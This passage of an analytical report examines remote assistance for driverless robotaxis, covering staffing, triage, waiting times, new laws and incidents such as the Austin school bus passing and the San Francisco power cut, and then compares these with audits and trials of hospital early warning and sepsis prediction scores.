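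The ratio is also compatible with very different workloads. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, an average of about 2,400 an hour. Suppose the operators are busy 70 percent of the time, the limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer almost 6,000 an hour, or about 2.5 per ride. If each takes 5 minutes, they can answer about 590, or one for every four rides. The operators may also spend more of their time waiting, in which case the cars need even less help.

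For the same reason, the ratio doesn't show that the staffing is safe. On a quiet day, 70 operators may have far too little to do. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 7 minutes, even if every operator could answer every request. A power cut like the one in San Francisco can make an adequate ratio inadequate within minutes. A safe ratio also depends on how often operators give wrong answers, which Waymo hasn't published.

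It is even harder to tell how much the triage software contributes. A fleet may need few operators because its cars rarely request help, because they resolve their own requests, because each answer takes seconds or because the software sends requests to the right people. Waymo credits improvements in its driving system for the falling number of requests per mile. To measure the effect of triage, a company could assign the same fleet's requests in order of arrival for some weeks and by its normal rules for others, then compare waiting times and errors. None of the seven describes such a comparison.

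### Network delay and waiting time

Markey asked for the average and longest time between a vehicle generating a request and a person starting to deal with it, which is close to the waiting time in the fan-out formula. The companies mostly supplied network delays instead, or argued that delay matters less because the vehicle stays in control. Waymo reports that the average time from request to answer, including the operator's time to review and respond, is "a matter of seconds".

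The Senate office treats the difference in delay between Waymo's US and Philippine centres, about 100 milliseconds, as a safety concern. A car at 25 miles an hour covers about a metre in that time, which could matter if the operator were steering. It matters much less when the operator needs several seconds to read a scene and the car checks the answer before acting. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

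The longest waits are probably a bigger risk, and an average can hide them. If 99 of 100 requests get an answer in 5 seconds and the remaining one takes eight and a half minutes, the average is still about 10 seconds.

Aurora designs its trucks to stay safe during a long wait for an operator, for example by pulling off the freeway if no one responds. This is sensible, but it works only if there is somewhere suitable to stop. The Senate office points out that such a fallback assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without the operator's guidance. Even a vehicle that has stopped safely may block a lane that an ambulance needs.

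### Legal duties on remote assistance

California began to write some of these practices into its rules in 2026, and approved new regulations on 28 April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The January draft, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), would require companies testing autonomous vehicles with remote assistance to describe to the state how they assign requests and how they decide how many operators must be available. Companies could assign a request only to an operator trained and certified for that type, and would have to keep a current list of the types each operator can answer. Operators would need a valid driver's licence and the ability to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop.

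The draft makes routing by certification a legal duty, but it doesn't set a minimum number of operators or a maximum wait for a vehicle's request. California's clearest time limit is for calls from emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, a remote operator has had to answer a company's dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

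Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. Companies will need enough communications capacity for their peak number of simultaneous remote sessions. They will also have to send technicians immediately after a crash or when a vehicle blocks traffic. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

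An earlier version of the bill applied the location and licence rules to remote assistants as well as drivers, according to the office of Senator Cortese, the bill's author. Waymo has about half of its operators in the Philippines and describes their work as assistance, so the signed law's narrower wording probably lets that arrangement continue. The bill also once required one remote operator for every three passenger vehicles, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment to change this to one for every five. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, those ratios would require 1,000 or 600 operators on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. Legal 500's summary of the signed law includes no staffing ratio.

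Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization and impose rigid mandates* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often vehicles request help. This is a reasonable objection, since a fleet that requests help once a day needs far fewer operators than one that requests it every ten minutes. But legislators can hardly base a rule on the request rate while companies keep it secret. A limit on waiting time would avoid the problem, because each company could meet it with more operators, better software or fewer cars. The capacity requirement is weaker because it ensures that there are enough connections for the sessions, but not enough people to answer them.

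Germany requires something close to Motional's design. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has covered driverless vehicles overseen by a human "technical supervisor". If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, propose manoeuvres to the supervisor and provide the information needed to judge them. The supervisor then decides whether to approve one. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it.

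This makes approval rather than veto the legal default. As with Motional's plans, the supervisor sees a proposal before forming a view, so the duty to provide information helps only if the supervisor has time to use it.

### What the companies' own accounts leave out

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their operators step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. That is a fair point, because one company may count every automatic question as a session while another counts only the answers, but each could solve the problem by publishing its definition with its figures. A fleet may also ask for help often because it sends many confirmation checks it could do without, so frequent help is weaker evidence against the companies' claims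 of autonomy than the Senate office suggests. Without the figures, though, outsiders cannot tell such a fleet from one that depends on its operators.

Operators' error rates would be a better measure of safety than the number of help requests. Several companies check their operators' answers, but none has published the results. Tesla's senior staff review randomly chosen cases, Waymo samples answers for quality, and May Mobility records operators' screens and turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations.

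Markey also asked about crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, although both pointed to federal crash data. Aurora replied that its operators only give advice and the truck stays in control. That doesn't answer the question, since advice can still contribute to a crash. A company that always regards the vehicle as the driver may be slow to count an operator's mistake as a cause.

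Companies' performance measures could encourage operators to approve requests quickly. Waymo judges its operators on correctness and handling time, and Motional judges its operators on successful completion and how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Waymo also suspends an operator's certification immediately after a mistake until the operator completes more training. This stops the operator from repeating the error but gives others a reason not to report their own. Aurora, by contrast, protects employees who report safety concerns from retaliation.

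According to the letters, Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's get a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, plus a lunch break. Laboratory studies rarely reproduce these conditions. Neither company has published whether its operators catch fewer errors late in a shift, though both could find out from their records.

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the training and daily practice of Waymo's remote assistance programme, including a visit of several days to one of its centres, and confirmed that they followed industry guidance. The audit is better evidence than a company's own description, but it concerns procedures, and Waymo's account of it includes no error rates or waiting times.

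The largest gap is failures that cars don't report. Waymo's operators don't look for cars in trouble. Zoox monitors its fleet, but its operators get involved only after a car sends a request. If a car misjudges its situation with enough confidence that it sends no request, riders, emergency officials or passers-by have to notice the problem. Tesla's riders can request help, but the car may be empty, and passers-by may not know whom to call. Random checks of trips that raised no request would find some of these failures, but none of the letters describes such checks.

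## Incident reports in which urgency or advice was wrong

Most wrong answers by operators are never made public. The best-documented one came to light in Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film the cars passing them. Investigators, reporters and the companies have also described failures at other points. A robot may send no request or ask the wrong question, the software may rank the request badly, or somebody may escalate a case that needed no help.

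### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

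The stopped car sent a help request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, and then an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same. There was no crash.

How the software ranked the request and how long the request waited for an answer are not public. The wait probably did no harm, because the car was already stopped where the law required, and the incident would have ended well if nobody had answered until the bus drove off.

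The operator answered an open question wrongly and the car accepted the answer, although Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice. The software had not proposed an answer, so the operator was not simply approving a suggestion.

The NTSB has not explained the operator's mistake. The picture may have been poor, or the operator may have thought the bus's signals were off because four drivers had passed it. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its lights were not flashing. With two separate questions, the software could at least have compared each answer with what the car's cameras had detected.

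A wrong "No" is also much worse than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing instead of keeping it waiting for a minute or so. Suppose that passing a loading bus is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, that the signals are equally likely to be active or inactive before anyone answers, and that operators are right 99 percent of the time. After one "No", there is still a 1 percent chance that the signals are active, so driving on is as bad on average as 10 minutes of delay, while waiting takes 1 minute. After a second "No" from another operator, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000 and driving on becomes the better choice. The chance falls this far only if the two operators err independently. If a truck blocks the camera's view of the lights, the second operator is likely to make the same mistake.

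The NTSB has not published a final report and is unlikely to do so before 2027. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave an estimate of 12 to 14 months when the investigation began in January 2026, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. The agency has since added another school bus passing in Austin, on 25 March 2026, to the investigation.

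### Cars that did not request help

Several earlier passings of school buses seem to have involved no operator. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that was letting students off. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and drove down the bus's whole left side past the extended stop arm.

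Waymo explained passings like this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Neither document mentions a help request.

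The software had misjudged urgency, although no queue was involved. Clearing the way for an ambulance is urgent, but a bus still loading children isn't about to move, so a car in front of it delays nobody. It was also a confident error, which detectors based on uncertainty tend to miss, as with the robot arms.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The update could not correct a wrong answer from an operator, and eight weeks later an operator wrongly answered "No".

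In the most serious case of a car acting alone, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her along the road. Cruise recalled the software the following month so that its cars would stay stopped after similar crashes.

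The software presumably pulled over by default because doing so is sensible after a minor scrape. Waiting for an operator would have blocked a lane for a few minutes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, an operator called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The two crashes were very different, but in Santa Monica a person had begun handling the case before the car moved again.

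In some other cases, it is less clear whether the cars failed to request help. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* mentions cars in Austin that drove past lowered railway crossing arms, and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to the companies in July 2026 that some driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones, and had obstructed ambulances. The cars may have detected nothing wrong, or they may have requested help and received bad answers, and an observer on the street could not tell which.

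When a car sends no request, the people around it have to raise the alarm. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, told reporters that a firefighter on a four-minute response will not have time to look up a car's owner and type. He wants one procedure for all companies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. Such plans help once somebody has noticed the car, but they don't improve its software's ability to detect the flares.

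### One question from many cars at once

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused the opposite problem, too many requests. A substation fire cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Some traffic lights failed around midday, and for several hours Waymo's cars had little trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the number of cars asking operators to confirm that they could cross at a dark light rose far above normal, and operators fell behind. Some of the waiting cars stopped before the junction, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them.

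Waymo suspended service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon. More than 60 cars had to be moved out of the way, according to the Los Angeles Times, and some had been blocking first responders.

Ranking helps only when requests get different scores. If every car sends a request to cross at an unlit traffic light, a score based only on the type of request is the same for all of them, and the queue falls back to order of arrival. The score should also reflect each car's situation, so that a car in the middle of a junction, or one with a fire engine behind it, comes before a car waiting at the kerb. Waymo has not explained how it ranked these requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether its software used this information.

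Even a perfect ranking can't clear a queue if requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose the operators give 6 answers a minute and the cars send 9 requests. After 20 minutes, 60 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 10 minutes. If the waiting cars also obstruct others, so that every ten of them cause one more request a minute, the backlog after 20 minutes is about 190 cars and the newest will wait more than half an hour. Answers can also go out of date, since a junction that was clear when the car sent its request may be full when the operator replies.

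Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests could cause spiralling delays, worse than those from a shortage of operators alone. He also thought it possible that the power cut had disrupted communications or that the cars had rejected their operators' advice. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the first explanation better than the other two but would also fit a well-sorted queue with too few people to answer it.

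Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. A company could automate this, for example by refusing new trips once the expected wait passes two minutes. In the example above, the queue reaches that point after about four minutes, when only 12 cars are waiting. Like Zoox's option of withdrawing robotaxis, a pause does little for the cars already on the road.

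Every car needed to know whether the lights were out across the area, so one person could have answered once for all of them. Waymo's new rule works in roughly this way, by giving its cars information about regional outages. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and kept them as the fleet grew.

When operators give many cars the same answer, a mistake in it affects all of them. If operators are wrong once in 100 answers, 300 separate answers contain 3 mistakes on average, while one answer shared by 300 cars has a 1 percent chance of being wrong for all of them. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the worst case is far worse, so a shared answer deserves much more checking. At 30 seconds each, 300 separate answers would take 150 minutes of operators' time, so three people could spend ten minutes each on the shared answer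 and still save two hours.

The rule also covers only the kind of surge that has already happened. Flooded streets or an earthquake would raise different questions, which the new information about power cuts would not help answer. The earlier escalation rule would be more general, because it passes a group of similar requests to a person, who could write one answer for all of them at the time.

### Riders who were only asleep

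Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. An operator tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

Emergency crews in Austin call such riders "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about sleepers in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3 percent of them ended with a trip to hospital, according to Roger Patterson of the local ambulance service. Austin officials have said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025. Robotaxi companies do not publish figures on these calls.

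A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger, but a remote operator has only a speaker and a camera. If the operator can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of a queue of three robots, where it was usually better to overestimate urgency than to underestimate it. Here, though, the delay falls on people outside the fleet, because an ambulance crew sent to wake a rider is not available for anyone else.

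These escalations are therefore not obviously needless. Suppose a better check, such as a sensor that detects breathing, ruled out 80 percent of the sleepers but also wrongly dismissed one real emergency in ten. Over those nine months, Austin would have had about 77 fewer calls and missed an average of 0.3 emergencies, or one every two and a half years. With ten times as many riders, it would miss one every three months. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often a missed ambulance call leads to a death, which the 3 percent figure doesn't show because some people go to hospital only as a precaution.

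Kasendar's case also shows that an escalation can be both unnecessary and late. He needed no ambulance, but a rider in cardiac arrest would not have survived such a wait. A company could reduce both errors by checking sooner and sending someone nearby to knock on the window. Robotaxi companies already pay gig workers to close doors that riders leave open. Bryant Walker Smith points out that companies have less incentive to solve such problems when a city's emergency services handle them.

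### Sorting the cases by the step that failed

The table sorts the cases by the first step that clearly failed. The San Francisco outage appears twice because the evidence doesn't establish whether ranking made the backlog worse.

| Step that failed | Case | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | Atlanta school bus, 2025 | Software put clearing the way above staying stopped | A fixed rule to stay until the stop arm is in |
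| No request | Cruise collision, 2023 | Software misread the crash and pulled over | Staying put until a person has looked |
| Wrong question | San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Each car asked about its own junction, not the shared cause | One checked answer for the whole area |
| Wrong rank (possible) | San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Cars blocking a junction may have waited behind cars that blocked nobody | A score that includes the car's position and what it blocks |
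| Wrong answer | Austin school bus, 2026 | An operator answered "No" while the signals were active | A second operator, or waiting for the bus to leave |
| Needless escalation | Sleeping riders, 2025 and 2026 | Operators called 911 for people who were asleep | A way to check breathing, or someone nearby to knock |

Almost none of the remedies in the last column would have helped in more than one case. More operators would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but the Austin car already had an operator's attention, and in Atlanta there was apparently nobody to add. A better urgency score could have changed only the San Francisco case.

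Asking for help was also not always safer. In Austin, the car had already stopped for the school bus, and its request let someone release it. In San Francisco, the software already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, so the cars were waiting for permission to do what they would have done anyway. In Atlanta and in the Cruise collision, the software's own plan was dangerous, and an operator might have stopped it if asked. A rule that makes cars ask more often would probably have improved the last two cases and worsened the first two. Standing still was the safe choice at a school bus and after a crash, but in San Francisco the stopped cars were themselves the problem.

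None of the cases involves an operator who approved a bad proposal from the software. This is only weak evidence that such approvals don't happen, because a bystander would need the company's records to tell whether a car was following a wrongly approved plan or an operator's wrong answer.

### How often the same steps go right

These cases became public because someone outside the company saw or filmed them, or because the company had to report them. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, counted 23 illegal passings of school buses by driverless cars in Austin and nine in Atlanta by the end of January 2026. Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin cases. A district without such cameras might have reported none, so the figures partly depend on which districts have them.

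CBS News quoted Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its vehicles have "thousands" of safe encounters with school buses each week across the country. If that means 3,000, there were about 60,000 encounters between mid-September and the end of January, and the 32 illegal passings would be about one in 1,900. This estimate could be far off because it divides the violations seen in two school districts by encounters in every city where Waymo operates, and nobody has published what counts as an encounter.

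Comparisons with human drivers also require knowing how often Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses. Five human drivers illegally passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and Waymo has noted that the district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But people drive past far more school buses in Austin than Waymo's cars do. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. It also asked for the criteria the software or an operator uses to decide that a car may pass one. NHTSA sent this letter more than a month before the operator in Novi wrongly decided that a car could pass.

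Counts over time can also mislead. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo cars into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known school bus passings had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks, when the fleet drove around 2 million miles a week, or 18 million miles. In the year after the update, leaving out the summer holidays, a fleet growing towards 4 million miles a week would have driven roughly 120 million. If the rate per mile had not changed, about 87 percent of the passings would have come after the update. A majority after the update could therefore be consistent with a large improvement. The update did not end the passings, though, and the inquiry is to determine their causes.

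One wrong "No" isn't enough to estimate even a rough error rate for the operators' answers. A company would expect one such error if operators tended to get one school bus question in 1,000 wrong and had answered about 1,000, or if they tended to get one in 20 wrong and had answered 20. The first rate might justify leaving the system alone, while the second would call for removing the question.

Companies' own accounts don't reliably supply the missing information. Cruise later admitted that its report to NHTSA on the 2023 collision had omitted the dragging. In the Santa Monica investigation, the public copy of Waymo's reply appears to have no answers to some of the regulator's questions, including whether the company took the car off the road afterwards.

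Successful cases become known mostly by chance, because there is nothing to report when an operator correctly answers "Yes" to a question about a school bus or a queue puts the right car first. In December 2025, a Waymo car detected "unusual activity" on the way to a San Francisco hospital, and an operator called the rider and then 911. The case made the news because the rider had given birth in the back seat.

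## Trials and audits of hospital early warning scores

Robotaxi companies publish little about help requests that went well, but hospitals know how nearly every patient's stay ended, whether or not software raised an alarm. Hospitals have also used urgency scores on hundreds of thousands of patients. Researchers can therefore count the emergencies a score missed, and a few studies have measured whether fewer patients died.

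### How vital signs become a required response

Many British hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The first version came out in 2012, and hospitals across the National Health Service adopted it, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Executive summary* (2017). A nurse takes six measurements, notes whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen, and gives each item 0 to 3 points, with more points for readings further from normal.

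Suppose a woman recovering from surgery has the readings below. The ranges come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Item | Her reading | Range it falls in | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 21 to 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94 to 95 | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Breathing air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 101 to 110 | 1 |
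| Pulse | 112 | 111 to 130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1 to 39.0 | 1 |

Her total is 7. A busy nurse might not worry about any one of these readings, but together they put her in the highest risk band.

Each band has a required response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires a registered nurse to assess any patient who scores 1 to 4 and decide whether to escalate. If a single reading scores 3, the nurse informs the medical team and checks the patient at least hourly. A total of 5 or more requires an urgent assessment by a clinician trained to treat acutely ill patients. At 7 or more, the response team must include staff with critical care skills, such as managing a patient's airway, according to the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017). In the last three cases, the nurse doesn't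 have to decide whether the patient is ill enough to call a doctor.

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* also recommends that staff record when they escalated, when somebody responded and how senior that person was. A hospital that follows this advice can calculate how long each serious case waited for a response, which is similar to the figure Senator Markey sought from the robotaxi companies.

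The bands are crude. If the nurse had counted 20 breaths instead of 22, the woman's total would have been 5. An oxygen saturation of 90 percent scores 3 points on the standard scale but none on a second scale for patients whose breathing disorder makes a lower target appropriate. A nurse who picks the wrong scale could summon a team needlessly or leave a seriously ill patient waiting. The score also reflects only the last set of readings, and a patient who scores 0 may wait 12 hours for the next.

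### The 2021 audit of the Epic sepsis model

Some hospitals use software to calculate the risk from a patient's electronic record. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes record software, released a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour.

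Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing and far below the accuracy Epic had reported. According to the summary of the audit in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases at the alert threshold and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the other stays.

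Across the whole group, these percentages mean the model missed about 1,800 of 2,700 sepsis cases, or two thirds. It flagged about 7,000 stays, 18 percent of the total, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Epic objected to the choice of threshold and, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, recommended a higher one for attending physicians and nurses to reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also miss more than two thirds of the cases, so it could not have fixed the model. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to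 patients. A company that buys a detector for its robot fleet could similarly disagree with its supplier over what counts as a failure.

### Alerts about patients already under treatment

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found a more basic problem when it measured the model's accuracy in three ways on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9 percent of them with sepsis. The first measurement included every score until the patient left hospital. The second included only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third included only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may show that somebody already suspected sepsis.

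| Scores counted | Pairs ranked correctly | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 47% | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a fifth of patients were flagged, and they were no more likely to have sepsis than patients in general.

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score, which researchers call label leakage. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors suspect it in 85 of them and order antibiotics. A model that raises a patient's score whenever it finds such an order flags all 85. If it also flags 3 of the other 15, it has caught 88 of the 100 cases, but only 3 of the alerts gave doctors new information. In the Michigan data, a relevant order came before the patient met the formal criteria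 in 85 percent of sepsis cases.

The 47 percent figure probably makes the model look a little worse than it was. A lactate test was the first order in nearly half of the cases, and doctors can order one without suspecting sepsis. Kamran and colleagues also judged each stay by its highest score, which gives a patient who stays for three days without sepsis more chances to reach a high score than one whose doctor orders a test after two hours. Epic pointed to studies that found benefits where hospitals used the model differently, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

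A detector that flags robots in trouble could develop the same flaw if its inputs include signs of an operator's attention, such as an open camera window or a recently lowered speed limit. It would perform very well when tested on the company's logs but would not help a robot that nobody was watching.

### Version 2 and its audits to 2026

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it live on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. It ranked 82 to 92 percent of pairs correctly, depending on the system, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the original version. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first relevant order, the new version still ranked 80 to 90 percent correctly, so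 much of the leakage seems to be gone. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

Despite the model's better ranking, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis when the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60 percent of cases. The workload also depends on how staff use the alerts. If they put flagged patients on a watch list for the rest of the stay, they check 4 to 8 alerts for each real case. If they want to know who will develop sepsis in the next four hours, they check 24 to 69.

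The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in a patient's first hour, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. With those patients included, the model flagged about 42 percent of cases in time instead of 60 percent.

Any test like this also depends on how researchers decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having it. Robot fleets have the same problem with silent failures. The definition can also put the start of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours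 before the definition's start time. An alert that comes 4 hours before that time counts as early in an audit but may reach a doctor 3 hours after treatment should have begun.

The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each system had tuned the model on its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original version's results also varied widely in outside tests, where it correctly ranked between 47 and 83 percent of pairs of a sepsis case and a non-case.

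### Whether fewer patients died

An accurate score can fail to help patients if staff ignore it or already know which patients are at risk. The studies that measured deaths are therefore the most useful, although some have stronger designs than others.

| System | Comparison | Size | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Alerts that staff confirmed within three hours, against the rest | 6,877 patients with sepsis, five hospitals | 3.3 percentage points lower |
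| Kaiser Permanente alert | High-risk patients with monitoring, against similar patients without it | 21 hospitals | 16 percent lower |
| CONCERN | Hospital units assigned at random to use the score or not | 74 units, 60,893 stays | 0.55 percent against 0.95 percent |

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, a sepsis alert. Their study included only patients whom the alert had flagged before antibiotics began, which largely avoids the leakage problem. The adjusted death rate was 18.7 percent lower in relative terms when staff responded quickly to the alert than when they responded slowly or not at all, which implies a rate of roughly 14.3 percent instead of 17.6 percent. But all of these patients were in hospitals with TREWS, so the study had no comparison group without it. Staff may also have responded faster to patients with obvious symptoms, or on wards with enough nurses,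 and either could affect survival. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is a stronger conclusion than the design supports.

Kaiser Permanente, a US health care provider, uses a model that scans patients' records hourly for signs that they are getting worse. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe the programme in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. The study ran from August 2016 to February 2019 and compared patients who reached the alert threshold with patients at similar risk whom the system was not monitoring, according to *Hospital alert system identifies at-risk patients, lowers mortality, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

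Nobody assigned these patients at random, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the difference. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, make this objection to most earlier studies of warning scores, which compared patients before and after a hospital adopted one. If a hospital also hired more nurses that year, the comparison can't separate their effect from the score's. A comparison group reduces the problem. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch alerts that also followed 8,470 admissions to units without alerts, so a change across the whole hospital would show up in both groups.

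CONCERN, published in 2025, provides the strongest evidence of the three because it randomly assigned which units used the score. NEJM Journal Watch reports the death rates in the table and calculates that the hospitals prevented one death for every 250 patients. If the two groups were the same size, about 170 patients died in one and 290 in the other. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the risk of death was more than 35 percent lower after adjustment.

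The CONCERN model deliberately uses signs that a nurse is worried, such as extra checks of vital signs, checks in the middle of the night, or more as-needed medicines. The original Epic model seems to have relied on clinicians' concerns by accident. The difference is that CONCERN's score goes to people who may not know what the nurse knows. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that nurses record their concerns throughout the patient's record, but that colleagues rarely look at these notes. A doctor learns little from an alert triggered by that doctor's own antibiotics order, but may learn a lot from a nurse's third visit in one night. In a robot fleet, a similar score could show a supervisor that several operators had looked at the same robot without opening a case.

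Such a score depends on how people record their work. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, the nurse researcher notes that nurses may enter vital signs later as a shift gets busier. The score could therefore lag when patients are sickest. She treats this as something to consider before adoption, not a flaw in the trial.

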